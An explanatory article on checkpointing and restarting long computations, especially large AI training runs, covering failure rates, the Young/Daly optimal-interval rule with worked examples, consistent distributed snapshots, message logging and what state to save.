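# Checkpoint and restart for interruptible computing and large AI training runs

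## What a checkpoint is and why long computations need one

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a computation's state that can be used to resume the computation. Loading that copy and continuing from it is a restart. If the program had already moved past the point of the copy, the restart is also a rollback, because the work done since then is lost. Supercomputer simulations and the training of large AI models run for weeks or months on machines that fail many times during a run, so these jobs usually rely on checkpoints to finish. Checkpoints also let people interrupt a job on purpose to lend out the machines, fix something or end the work altogether.

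### The state of a running program

A program on a disk is a fixed list of instructions, but a running program, called a process, also has a state that changes constantly. *The Abstraction*, a chapter of an operating-systems textbook, lists the parts of this state: the contents of the program's memory, the values in the processor's registers (small slots for the numbers in use), the program counter (the position in the code), and the program's open files. A textbook from Green Tea Press adds any input or output still under way, such as a packet the program is waiting to receive over the network.

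Every ordinary computer constantly saves and restores part of this state. To share one processor among several programs, the operating system stops one program, copies its registers into memory, loads the registers of another, and later puts the first set back. The first program then continues from the instruction where it stopped. Switching is fast because the program's memory stays where it was. A checkpoint has to include the memory too, and it has to be stored somewhere that will survive the failure. Treaster's *A Survey of Fault-Tolerance and Fault-Recovery Techniques in Parallel Systems* uses the standard term "stable storage" for such a place. It can be a disk on another machine, or the memory of other machines if the job only has to survive one failure at a time.

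According to CRIU's *Checkpoint/Restore* page, the Linux tool saves a running program by freezing it and all its sub-processes, then writing their memory, registers and open files to disk. To restore the program, it creates new processes, reopens the files, puts the memory back at its old addresses and lets the processes run.

A checkpoint may not cover the whole system, though. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) gives open network connections and files on other machines as examples of what a checkpoint might miss. If a program is saved while a connection is open, then after a restart its memory still describes an open connection, but the computer at the other end may have closed it. A program that keeps nearly all its state in its own memory avoids most of this problem, and a training run comes close to that.

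### How a large model learns, one step at a time

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them by repeating one short routine, the training step:

1. The chips take a batch of text and run it through the model, which predicts each next piece of the text. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a book from the AI company Hugging Face, gives typical batch sizes of 4 to 60 million tokens (words or parts of words).
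2. Working backward from the errors, the chips compute a gradient for every weight. The gradient is a number that gives how much the error would change if that weight went up slightly.
3. The chips exchange their gradients and combine them.
4. The training algorithm, or optimizer, uses the combined gradients to update every weight once.

One chip has far too little memory to train a large model. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* counts 16 bytes per weight, in the usual number formats, for the weights, the gradients and the optimizer state. The optimizer state consists of the running averages and full-precision weights that the training algorithm keeps beside the model. A model with 405 billion weights therefore needs 6,480 gigabytes. An H100, a common training chip, has 80, so holding one copy takes 81 chips and leaves no memory for computation.

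A replica is one complete copy of the model, spread over many chips in this way. Big runs use several replicas and give each its own share of the batch. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes replicas of thousands of chips each. At the end of a step, each chip exchanges gradients with the chips that hold the same slice of the model in the other replicas. These chips all compute the same total and make the same update, so the replicas stay identical. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, describes the same exchange for the simplest case, in which each chip holds a whole copy.

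The exchange cannot finish until every chip has contributed, so chips that finish early wait, and the whole job runs at the speed of the slowest chip. Steps in Meta's runs take about 20 seconds, so this wait happens roughly three times a minute.

### Why one broken part stops the whole job

In the older cluster programs that Treaster surveys, when one machine crashes, the others can continue, though they no longer receive its output. Synchronous training stops within seconds, because the remaining chips reach the gradient exchange and cannot complete it without the failed chip.

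It is hard to continue without the broken chip, because it held a slice of its replica and the rest of the replica cannot compute anything useful without that slice. *SPARe* (2026), which proposes a scheme for training through failures, notes that a single failed machine typically interrupts its whole group. The communication software is another obstacle because, as Salpekar and colleagues explain, such libraries typically need the full list of members at the start and do not support changing it later. So the conventional procedure is to stop every chip, replace the bad one, reconnect all of them and restart from the last checkpoint. Meta and Google have built systems in which the healthy part keeps training, but those took considerable engineering.

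If any one failure stops the job, then the number of parts decides how often the job stops. Write *m* for the average time that one chip runs before it fails, and *N* for the number of chips. In any hour each chip has a chance of about 1/*m* of failing. The job as a whole therefore expects *N*/*m* failures an hour, and its mean time between failures, *M*, is

*M* = *m* / *N*.

Doubling the number of chips in a job halves the average time between interruptions, *M*. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses a failure rate of one per chip every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. At that rate, a job running on 16,384 chips has *M* = 50,000 / 16,384, or about 3 hours.

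The estimate agrees with real life because Epoch AI derived the 50,000 hours from a real run of that size. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips for 54 days and, according to *MoFa* (2025), had 419 unexpected failures, about one every three hours. The 50,000 hours spreads all of these failures over the chips, including those not caused by a broken chip. Separate measurements support the scaling rule. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) measured an average of 47.7 days between failures for jobs on 8 chips and 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024. The larger jobs used 128 times as many chips, and dividing 47.7 days by 128 predicts 8.9 hours, which is fairly close. The rule assumes that parts fail independently, so it doesn't cover events such as a power cut to the whole building, whose frequency has little to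 do with *N*.

Three hours between failures would be tolerable if the job took one hour. It is hopeless for a job that takes weeks and has no checkpoints. If failures arrive at random, the chance of getting through a single day without one is about 1 in 2,600. A formula in Epoch AI's appendix gives the average time to complete *W* hours of work when every failure sends the job back to the beginning:

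*M* × (e^(*W*/*M*) − 1).

For one day's work and the *M* above, that comes to about 330 days, even if every restart is instantaneous. If the job instead saves its state after each hour of work, and saving takes no time, the same formula applies to each hour separately and the day's work takes a little over 28 hours. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the smaller exponent, because checkpoints divide one long stretch that must finish without a failure into many short ones.

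### What an interruption costs

Saving and restarting take time. The timeline below follows a hypothetical failure from the last save before it until the job has caught up.

| Clock | What happens | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | All chips stop to save a checkpoint | 1 minute, saving |
| 12:01 | Training continues | none yet |
| 12:21 | One chip fails and the rest wait for it | 10 minutes, detecting the fault |
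| 12:31 | The system swaps out the chip, starts the program again everywhere and loads the checkpoint | 10 minutes, restarting |
| 12:41 | Training begins again from the 12:00 state | 20 minutes, redoing lost work |
| 13:01 | The job is back where it was at 12:21 | |

The job spends time *c* saving each checkpoint, whether or not a failure occurs. After a failure, it must repeat the work done since the last save, which ranges from almost nothing to the entire checkpoint interval, *T*, and averages *T*/2. Saving more often increases the time spent on checkpoints but reduces the work repeated after a failure, so the best interval balances the two.

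Failures can take a long time to detect because a dead chip looks the same as a slow one to the chips waiting for it. The software therefore waits for a fixed time before it gives up. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports a default of ten minutes for NCCL, the communication library commonly used on Nvidia chips, a setting meant to avoid needless restarts. When the time runs out, the error may come from a healthy machine. Kokolis and colleagues describe a case in which one worker reports a timeout because another got stuck loading data and never started the exchange.

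The restart time, *R*, is the time taken by detection and restarting. It runs from the interruption to the first new step, excluding the redone work. Epoch AI and Kokolis and colleagues both count three sources of lost time where the timeline has four, because they don't list detection separately. Listing it separately is useful here because a deliberate stop has no fault to detect.

Every chip in the job loses these minutes. In a job of 16,384 chips, the 41 minutes lost because of one chip come to about 11,000 chip-hours.

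The usual summary measure is goodput, the share of elapsed time that a job spends on work kept in the final result. In the example, 20 minutes of training survived out of 61 minutes elapsed, so goodput was about 33%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports 77.0% for a training run that lasted 21.9 days. About a third of the missing time came from the 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes, not from failures.

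Goodput also overstates a run's efficiency, because it counts slow steps after a restart as good time if the run keeps them. The Beam run took most of an hour after each restart to return to nearly its usual speed.

Companies define goodput and related measures differently, and a job can score well on one measure but poorly on another, so it helps to check the definitions before comparing figures. Kokolis and colleagues use "goodput" for the productive work of an entire cluster. They call the figure for a single job its effective training time ratio, and count time spent in the queue against the job. Google's *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) splits goodput into layers: how often a job has all its chips, how often it makes progress once it has them, and how close that progress comes to the hardware's limit.

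### Crash, preemption, pause and permanent stop

Failures are the reason engineers built this machinery, but it serves three other kinds of interruption as well.

A crash comes without warning and without anyone's decision. The program has no chance to save, so it loses everything since the last checkpoint.

In a preemption, the owner of a machine takes it back from a program that is still running, often to give it to a more important job. There may be a notice period, a short time between the warning and the loss of the machine, in which the program can save. Preemption is commonplace on shared machines. On the larger of the two Meta research clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, it ended 10% of jobs, while faulty machines ended 0.1%. (The faults hit the big jobs hardest, so they did far more damage than that number suggests.)

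A pause is a stop that people order with the intention of resuming. Lending out the Beam cluster paused training while the machines were used for other work. A stop is permanent if nobody restarts the job afterward.

For the last three, much depends on how the stop happens. In a drain, the program finishes its current unit of work, saves and exits. A hard kill stops it immediately, with no chance to save. If a person, rather than a fault, had stopped the job at 12:21 in the earlier timeline and wanted it back later, a drain would have taken a minute for the save and perhaps ten for the eventual restart. A hard kill would have meant the same ten minutes for the restart plus 20 minutes of lost work. Recovering from the crash took 40 minutes from the moment of failure, since the system also had to discover that something was wrong. A drain takes a little longer to stop the job, but in a training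 run the delay is a single step, which is the unit of work, plus a save.

A checkpoint does not record whether the program was being paused or stopped for good. In the checkpointing tool CRIU, a separate setting determines what happens to the program after the save. CRIU kills the program by default, but it can also leave it frozen or running. The manual calls leaving it running "pretty dangerous" because the program may delete files or change network connections that the saved copy depends on. The saved copy is the same in all three cases. Someone can therefore restart a job that was meant to stop for good, as long as its checkpoint still exists and they have the machines to run it.

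## How often to save

The best checkpoint interval depends almost entirely on the time *c* needed to save a checkpoint and the mean time between failures *M*, and a simple rule relates the interval to both.

### The rule

Suppose a job works for a time *T*, pauses for *c* to save, and repeats. Saving takes up a share *c*/*T* of the time. (Strictly it is *c*/(*T* + *c*), but *c* is usually tiny next to *T*.) A failure arrives once every *M* on average and costs the restart time *R* plus an average of *T*/2 in redone work, since it is equally likely at any point between two saves. The share of time lost is therefore

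*c*/*T* + (*T*/2 + *R*)/*M*.

A longer interval shrinks the first term and raises the second. To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to *T*, which gives −*c*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*), and set the result to zero:

*T* = √(2*cM*).

At this interval, saving takes as much time as redoing lost work. Together they take up a fraction √(2*c*/*M*) of the running time, and restarts add *R*/*M*. The restart time does not affect the best interval, because a restart takes equally long whether the last save was a minute ago or an hour ago.

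Because of the square roots, a job that moves to four times as many chips should save twice as often, and it will still lose twice as large a share of its time to saving and redoing lost work. That share stays constant only if saves become faster by the same factor as failures become more frequent.

The rule dates from 1974, when Young published *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. Engineers often call it the Young/Daly formula because Daly later refined it. Epoch AI derived it independently for AI training and learned of Young's work only afterward. The rule is still in everyday use. For example, *Leto* (2026), which describes a recovery system for training runs, uses it to set the intervals for some of the systems it compares, in training steps instead of minutes.

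### A worked example

Epoch AI applies the rule to Meta's Llama 3 run. A checkpoint of that model needs 12 of the 16 bytes per weight counted earlier, since the next step computes new gradients anyway. For 405 billion weights that makes 4,860 gigabytes. Meta's storage could take in 2,000 gigabytes a second, so *c* = 2.43 seconds. With 16,384 chips, *M* is 3.05 hours, or about 10,990 seconds. Then

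*T* = √(2 × 2.43 × 10,990) ≈ 231 seconds, or 3.9 minutes,

and the loss from saving and redoing is √(2 × 2.43 / 10,990), or about 2.1%. Other intervals do worse:

| Interval | Saving | Redoing | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.05% | 0.27% | 4.3% |
| 2 minutes | 2.03% | 0.55% | 2.6% |
| 3.9 minutes | 1.05% | 1.05% | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 0.41% | 2.73% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.14% | 8.19% | 8.3% |

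The loss changes little near the best interval. An interval *k* times the best one multiplies the loss by (*k* + 1/*k*)/2, so an interval twice or half as long as it should be raises the loss by only 25%. Saving once an hour, a common rule of thumb on supercomputers, would waste more than 16% of the running time here.

The 2.1% leaves out restarts. After a failure, each of the run's 128 replicas has to read the checkpoint from the same storage, which Epoch AI estimates takes about five minutes. Dividing five minutes by *M* gives 2.7%, so restarting adds more than saving and redoing work put together, and the total is 4.8%. Five minutes is also an underestimate, because it covers only the reading. If detection and restarting take 20 minutes, as in the earlier timeline, restarts alone would add 10.9%, and changing the interval between saves would not reduce that.

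### The exact form, and where the simple rule fails

The simple rule assumes that a job never fails twice in one interval and never fails while it is saving or restarting. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, dropped these assumptions. Failures in Daly's model are exponentially distributed, meaning that the chance of a failure in the next minute is always the same, however long the job has been running. The average time to complete and save one interval's work is then

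*M* × e^(*R*/*M*) × (e^((*T*+*c*)/*M*) − 1).

This is the earlier formula for finishing a stretch of work without a failure, applied to a stretch of length *T* + *c*, with an extra factor for restarts. Dividing by *T* gives the time per unit of useful work, which is smallest when

*T* = *M* × (1 + LambertW(−e^(−1−*c*/*M*))).

LambertW(*x*) is the number *w* for which *w* × e^*w* = *x*. It has no expression in elementary functions, so Daly also gives a version for a pocket calculator:

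*T* = √(2*cM*) × [1 + (1/3)√(*c*/2*M*) + (1/9)(*c*/2*M*)] − *c*,

with *T* = *M* if *c* is 2*M* or more. A job that uses it takes at most 0.2% longer than one that uses the exact optimum. For Llama 3 the correction shortens the interval by less than two seconds.

It matters more when saves are slow. Daly simulated a job of 500 hours with *c* = 5 minutes and *R* = 10 minutes, at three failure rates:

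| *M* | Simple rule | Daly's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 120 minutes | 117 minutes |
| 6 hours | 60 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 12.2 minutes | 9.1 minutes |

The simple model predicted the running time well in the first case, less well in the second, and failed completely in the third, where it gave an impossible lost share of about 150%. The interval it recommends for the third case is still usable, though. By Daly's exact expression, saving every 12.2 minutes, as the simple model recommends, makes the job take 5.15 times as long as it would without failures, compared with 5.01 times for saving every 9.1 minutes.

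Epoch AI's appendix has a slightly different exact form, *T* = *M* × (1 + LambertW((*c*/*M* − 1)/e)), which assumes that a failure never interrupts a save. The two forms agree when *c* is small. They differ widely when a save takes as long as the average time between failures, which Epoch AI expects to happen at around 70 million chips for a model the size of Llama 3. At that point, even with instant restarts, the job takes 2.7 times as long as it would without failures under Epoch AI's form, and 6.3 times as long under Daly's. Daly's figure is more believable, since there is no reason to expect chips to stop failing during a save.

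The sources disagree about whether *R* belongs in the formula. Daly's first approximation was √(2*c*(*M* + *R*)), but *R* does not appear in the exact solution. *A Utilization Model for Optimization of Checkpoint Intervals* (2019) also finds an optimum that does not depend on *R*. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), by Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia, does include *R*. It maximizes the share of time the job does useful work and arrives at *T* = *c* + √(*c*² + 2*c*(*M* + *R*)).

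The difference comes from how they treat redone work. Saxena and colleagues add it to the repair time, during which no further failure can occur. But redoing work is ordinary computation, and the chips can fail again during it. Allowing for that removes *R* from the optimal interval, so Daly's exact result looks right. In practice the choice hardly matters. With *M* at one hour, *c* at 30 seconds and *R* at 16 minutes, the Nvidia formula gives 9.2 minutes and Young's gives 7.7, and the total time lost is nearly the same at either interval. *SPARe* uses the Nvidia formula for runs on more than 100,000 chips, but predicts that restarts will be the main source of lost time at that scale, and reducing that loss requires other methods.

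### A real run measured against the rule

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster-management software company Lablup, provides figures from practice for comparison. It covers 55 days of training a 102-billion-weight model, with the job using 480 of a cluster's 504 chips at any time. The training had three phases, each using longer pieces of text than the last. Lablup estimated *M* at 56.2 hours and the time lost to each save at 18 to 31.7 seconds.

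| Phase (text length in tokens) | Save cost | Actual interval | Best interval | Actual loss | Least loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 18 s | 133.5 min | 44.9 min | 2.20% | 1.33% |
| 32,000 | 31.7 s | 199 min | 59.7 min | 3.22% | 1.77% |
| 100,000 | 30 s | 81.5 min | 58.1 min | 1.82% | 1.72% |

In the last phase, the job saved every 81.5 minutes and came within 0.1 percentage points of the optimum, but that phase accounts for only 21 of the 523 saves. For most of the run, the interval was about three times too long, but even this lost the job less than one percentage point. These figures exclude restarts, where loading the checkpoint and data took 33 minutes on average and added another 1%.

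The inputs are rough. Lablup inferred how long each save paused training from bursts of writing in measurements taken every 30 seconds, and training may have resumed before a burst ended. *M* is 1,294 hours of training divided by 23 abnormal endings, but operators caused some of those endings. A planned stop with a save beforehand destroys no work, so it should not count toward *M*. Leaving such stops out would raise *M* and lengthen the best interval, so the run was probably somewhat closer to the optimum than it appears in the table.

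Lablup's storage figures also suggest that Epoch AI's 2.43 seconds is too low. During saves, the cluster wrote at an average of 16% of the storage system's maximum speed. If Meta's storage had also run at 16% of its maximum, a Llama 3 save would have taken about 15 seconds, the best interval between saves would have been 9.6 minutes, and the loss would have been 5.3%.

The rule also doesn't account for the storage space checkpoints take up. Lablup's storage use grew by about 510 terabytes over the 55 days, mostly from checkpoints. Saving at the best interval in the first phase would have produced three times as many checkpoints, so the operators would have had to delete old ones more aggressively.

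### Failures that do not follow the model

Real failures come in bursts, and *M* changes over a machine's life. In *Checkpoint/Restart in Practice*, El-Sayed and Schroeder checked how much this matters, using logs of 23,600 failures on 20 supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory. On some of these systems, a failure was 3.7 times as likely in the week after a network failure as in an average week. Failure rates were often high when a system was new and could jump again later, for example after a software upgrade.

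The two researchers replayed each log against a simulated job that used the whole machine, with saves that took from 20 seconds to an hour. They compared Young's interval with the best fixed interval, which they found by trying the entire range. In most cases, the waste under Young's interval was within 2% of the best.

Part of the explanation is that the rule assumes very little about how failures are distributed. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that the average time from the last save to a failure is half the interval between saves, *T*/2, whatever the distribution. Lablup's data fit this reasonably well. The 23 abnormal endings lost an average of 0.98 hours, compared with 1.1 hours for half the run's usual save interval.

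Because the curve is flat near its minimum, a moderate error in *M* adds little waste. Overestimating *M* by a factor of two makes the interval 1.4 times too long, which by the expression above increases waste to 6% above the minimum. El-Sayed and Schroeder measured 5–10% in their simulations. They also found that averaging the gaps between failures over the past month or more worked about as well as knowing *M* in advance. More elaborate methods, which adjusted the interval to the type of the last failure or the time since it, helped little. The best of them predicted the next failure from the pattern of recent gaps and cut waste by an average of 4% compared with Young's rule.

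Slow detection can make the rule's interval too short when a fault corrupts the computation without stopping it, because the job may save the corrupted state before anyone notices. Saxena and colleagues calculate that when detection takes longer than the usual best interval, the interval should be slightly longer than the detection time. They also advise keeping more than one checkpoint. A dead chip does not cause this problem, because the job saves nothing while the other chips wait for it.

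### Saving in the background

So far *c* has been the full time of a save. Most large training systems now pause only long enough to copy the state into ordinary memory, then write it to storage while training continues, so only the pause counts as *c*. In *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training*, Andersen, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured a pause of 28.6 seconds for a blocking save and 8.4 seconds for a background save, using a model with 3 billion weights on a single chip. At Meta, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* that background saving and related changes cut the pause by 77% across the company's recommendation models. By the rule, a cut of that size halves both the best interval and the time lost to saving and redoing work.

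Even with background saving, there is a limit to how often a run can save, because each write has to finish before the next begins, or unfinished copies pile up in memory. In tests by Andersen and colleagues, a write took about as long as 32 training steps. With a save every 100 steps, training with background saves ran at 89% of its speed without saves, compared with 70% for blocking saves. With a save every 10 steps, the figures were 23% and 19%.

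Write time also increases the work lost in a failure, which the simple formula leaves out. A checkpoint can't be used until it is completely written, so a failure during a save sends the job back to the previous checkpoint. If a save takes time *w*, the average work lost per failure rises from *T*/2 to about *T*/2 + *w*. This adds *w*/*M* to the fraction of time lost but does not change the best interval.

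PyTorch, the project behind a widely used training library, measured save times on 432 chips training a Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights. Improved background saving cut the pause from 18.5 seconds to 1.5, but the full save still took about 135 seconds. If the job fails once an hour, the rule gives an interval of 104 seconds, which is too short for a save to finish. Saving every 135 seconds instead loses 3.0% of running time to pauses and redone intervals, and the slow write adds another 3.8%. Writing to disks inside the training machines lengthened the pause to 2.3 seconds but cut the full save to 47 seconds, which by the same arithmetic reduces the total loss to 4.9%.

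The system in the *Beam Model Technical Report* reduces this loss differently, by running its saving service separately from the training job. If the job crashes, the service can still finish writing a checkpoint that was already copied to memory. This should work after a software crash, but not after a power loss, which erases the machine's memory.

### What the interval means for a stop

A hard kill, like a crash, loses *T*/2 of work on average and *T* at most, plus up to *w* if the job saves in the background. For Llama 3 at the best interval, the average loss is about two minutes on 16,384 chips, or about 530 chip-hours. Lablup's cluster is much smaller but saves only every 133.5 minutes, so it would redo over an hour of work on average and also lose about 530 chip-hours.

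An operator who can choose when to stop a run can lose less work than average by stopping shortly after a save. Some operators in Lablup's data did this and lost only three to six minutes. Ding and colleagues propose the same approach for preemption. Each training job would report its progress to the scheduler, which could then take machines from jobs that have just saved.

A drain loses almost no work, but it has to wait for the whole checkpoint to be written, whereas a routine save does most of its writing while training continues. On PyTorch's test system, a drain to remote storage would take about 135 seconds plus the rest of the current step, while a routine save interrupts training for only 1.5 seconds.

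## Which saved states a computation can safely restart from

A program on one machine can restart from any complete copy of its state. When a job runs as many processes on many machines, each process saves its own part of the state, and the saved parts must be consistent about which messages the processes have exchanged. Otherwise, the restarted job may lose a message or act on it twice.

### Consistent states

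*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the standard definition of consistency. A combined state of several processes is consistent if every message it records as received is also recorded as sent.

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) uses the example of two processes that pass a single token back and forth. If process A saves its state while it has the token, then sends the token to process B, and B saves its state after receiving it, the two checkpoints together contain two tokens. If the token were a payment of $100, restarting from these checkpoints would leave the $100 in both accounts.

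Now suppose A saves after sending the token and B saves before receiving it. Neither process's checkpoint contains the token, but the combined state is consistent because messages spend time in transit in any normal run. The combined checkpoint must also include the message, or the token will be lost after a restart.

According to Elnozahy and colleagues, a state is consistent if it could have occurred in a run without failures and agrees with any output the system has already sent to the outside world. The state need not have occurred in the run being restarted.

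### The domino effect

If processes save without coordinating, their checkpoints may be inconsistent with each other. In the example below, A and B take five checkpoints in an hour, and every message arrives almost immediately.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | B sends a message to A |
| 10 | A saves |
| 15 | A sends a message to B |
| 20 | B saves |
| 25 | B sends a message to A |
| 30 | A saves |
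| 35 | A sends a message to B |
| 40 | B saves |
| 45 | B sends a message to A |
| 50 | A saves |
| 55 | A sends a message to B |
| 60 | A fails |

A goes back to its checkpoint from minute 50, before it sent the message of minute 55. B has already received that message, so B has to go back to minute 40. This undoes the message that B sent at minute 45, but A's checkpoint from minute 50 records that message as received, so A has to go back again, to minute 30. By the same reasoning, B returns to minute 20, A to minute 10, and then both to the start. This is called the domino effect, and here it makes all five checkpoints useless.

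Processes can limit the work lost in a failure by attaching a checkpoint number to each message and recording which checkpoints depend on which. After a failure, they use these records to find the latest consistent set of checkpoints. They also have to keep old checkpoints that a restart might need. Elnozahy and colleagues give an upper limit of *N*(*N* + 1)/2 useful checkpoints for *N* processes, or about 134 million for 16,384 processes.

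### Taking a snapshot of a running system

Chandy and Lamport's algorithm records a consistent state while the program keeps running. The processes share no clock or memory, so they can't all save at the same instant. The algorithm assumes that they communicate through one-way channels that lose no messages and deliver them in the order sent, after any finite delay. It also assumes that no process fails during the snapshot.

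1. Any process can begin. It saves its own state, then sends a special message, called a marker, on each of its outgoing channels before sending anything else there.
2. When another process receives its first marker, it saves its own state before handling any further messages from that channel. It records that channel as empty and sends markers on all its own outgoing channels.
3. On each of its other incoming channels, a process records the messages that arrive after it has saved its state and before the marker arrives. These are the messages in transit. The process that began the snapshot does this for all its incoming channels.
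4. The snapshot is complete when every process has received a marker on every incoming channel.

The marker separates messages sent before the sender saved its state from those sent afterward. Because messages arrive in order, the later ones arrive after the marker, so the receiver has always saved its own state by the time it handles them. No saved state can therefore show a message as received but not sent.

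The resulting snapshot may show a state that never occurred. Suppose A saves its state, sends a marker to B and then sends B a message. B then sends A a message before the marker arrives. When the marker arrives, B saves its state. The snapshot shows that B has sent its message and A has not, although A sent first. But neither send depended on the other, so they could have happened in the opposite order. Chandy and Lamport prove that swapping such independent events can always turn the real run into another possible run that has the same beginning and end and passes through the recorded state.

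Borrill (2026) objects in *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* that AI clusters violate the algorithm's assumptions, because their networks can reorder messages and their machines can fail during a save. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a remedy for reordering, in which the sender attaches the marker to every message it sends after saving, so whichever of those messages arrives first carries the marker.

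A failure during a save can leave the checkpoint incomplete. Borrill calculates that if a job saves 4,000 pieces and each succeeds with a probability of 99.99%, all of them succeed only 67% of the time. A job can recover from an incomplete save if it saves in two stages. Each process first writes a tentative checkpoint and keeps its old one. A coordinator declares the new checkpoint valid only after all processes have confirmed success. If the attempt fails, the job loses some time but can still use the previous checkpoint. This method can still fail if the storage system confirms a write and later loses it.

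### Coordinated checkpoints and message logs

In the simplest form of coordinated checkpointing, a coordinator tells all processes to stop, and each process saves its state once the messages in transit have arrived. Chandy and Lamport's algorithm achieves the same result without stopping the processes.

Message logging lets each process save on its own schedule. Between checkpoints, the system records every message the process receives, in order, along with any other event whose outcome the program does not determine. After a process fails, it loads its last checkpoint and receives the same messages in the same order. If the program is otherwise deterministic, meaning that the same state and inputs always lead to the same results, the process returns to the point where it failed.

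This method has three versions. Pessimistic logging stores each event before it can affect anything else, which slows normal running. Optimistic logging stores events in the background, so a crash can lose the latest entries and force other processes to roll back. In causal logging, a process attaches its unstored log entries to the messages it sends, so every process that depends on an event also has a record of it.

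| Method | Farthest rollback | Checkpoints kept per process | What must happen before output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated checkpoints | To the start | Several | No method guarantees a safe output |
| Coordinated checkpoints | Last joint checkpoint | One | All processes save |
| Pessimistic log | Failed process's last checkpoint | One | Nothing extra |
| Optimistic log | Possibly several checkpoints | Several | Several processes store their logs |
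| Causal log | Failed process's last checkpoint | One | The process stores the log entries it holds |

Researchers designed many of these methods in the 1980s, when networks were slow and coordinating processes took a long time. By 2002, coordination took far less time than writing the state to storage, and Elnozahy and colleagues concluded that coordinated checkpoints were better overall than uncoordinated ones. They thought message logging was still useful mainly for programs that often interact with the outside world.

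### Output that cannot be taken back

A cash machine can't recover money it has already paid out. If the bank's computer crashes after the payment and restarts from an earlier state, its records may show that the money is still in the account. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must therefore ensure that it can recover the state from which it sends that output. Elnozahy and colleagues trace this "output commit problem" to work by Strom and Yemini in 1985.

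One solution is to delay the output until the system has saved that state. With coordinated checkpoints, the output must wait for every process to save, which would take more than two minutes on PyTorch's test system. The other solution is to log the events that led to the output, so that the system can replay them and reach the same state. Logging is usually much faster because a log entry is far smaller than a checkpoint. The outside world may not be able to repeat an input, so a common approach is to store each input before the program processes it.

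With either solution, the restarted program may still send the same output twice, so the receiver must be able to recognize repeats. An AI agent that sends emails or makes purchases has to handle these problems, but a training run can mostly ignore them because it sends so little to the outside world.

### Why training reaches a consistent state at every step

In synchronous training, the gradient exchange already coordinates the processes. At the end of a step, every chip has received that step's messages and applied the update. If every chip saves after step 5,000, the saved states are consistent without markers or a record of messages in transit. As *GoCkpt* (2025) explains, each step number identifies one version of the weights and one version of the optimizer state, and a checkpoint normally saves the two together.

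The chips don't have to stop for long to save a state. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) points out that the weights and optimizer state don't change while the chips run the next batch through the model and compute its gradients, so a background save can copy them then, as long as it finishes before the next update. A failure during an update can leave some chips one step ahead of others, which is why *FFTrainer* keeps the two latest copies of the optimizer state.

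The state of the programs that prepare the training data is harder to save because these programs work ahead of the chips. In an example from *ByteCheckpoint* (2024), collecting about one gigabyte of state from four such programs stops training for around 8 seconds. ByteCheckpoint avoids most of this delay by having the programs prepare their state during the step before the save.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, can lack this natural meeting point. Some machines generate the attempts while others update the model, and the two groups may run at different speeds. According to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), recovery then has to coordinate the saved state with the parts of the system that are still running.

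### What to save besides the weights

**Optimizer state.** Adam, the most common type of optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight: *m*, the average gradient, and *v*, the average squared gradient. It changes the weight by the learning rate times *m*/√*v*. With the usual settings, each step moves *m* 10% of the way toward the new gradient *g*, and *v* 0.1% of the way toward *g*². If both averages restart from zero late in training, the first step gives

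*m*/√*v* = 0.1*g* / √(0.001*g*²) ≈ 3.2 (ignoring the sign of *g*).

Normally the ratio is below 1, because positive and negative gradients partly cancel in *m* but not in *v*. So the weights suddenly move more than three times as far as usual. Adam corrects for averages that start at zero, but the correction depends on the step count and has almost no effect late in training. Resetting the step count too would bring the ratio down to 1, which is still higher than normal.

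*Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) offers this as a plausible explanation for the temporary rise in error when a training method adds new weights late in a run. The error gradually falls again as the averages fill up. *DataStates-LLM* calls the optimizer state essential to a successful restart, which may be too strong. In *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026), a small image classifier with a simpler optimizer reached 85.1% accuracy when it lost this state at every interruption and 86.1% when it kept it, with noise of 0.3 to 0.5 points. A large run would probably recover from the loss too, but with a serious setback.

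A run that loses its position in the training data may start again from the beginning of the data. If Llama 3 had done this after each of its 419 failures, it would probably never have got past the first day's worth of text in 54 days. The position includes half-used text that the loading program always has in memory, because the program shuffles documents and cuts them into pieces of equal length. PyTorch's *Stateful DataLoader* can save this state partway through the data. *Zephon* (2026) describes a method much like message logging, in which the loader processes the unfinished pieces again after a restart and drops the part that the model has already received. This method also works when the job restarts on a different number of chips.

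Training uses random numbers to shuffle data and, in some models, to switch off parts of the network temporarily. If a run restarts without its saved random-number state, it usually continues just as well, but nobody can reproduce it exactly. *Goku* (2025), which describes a set of video models, gives reproducibility and debugging as reasons to save this state. *CropCop* (2026), which describes a plant-disease classifier, reduces the problem by calculating the random changes to each image from a fixed seed, the number of the pass through the data and the image's identifier.

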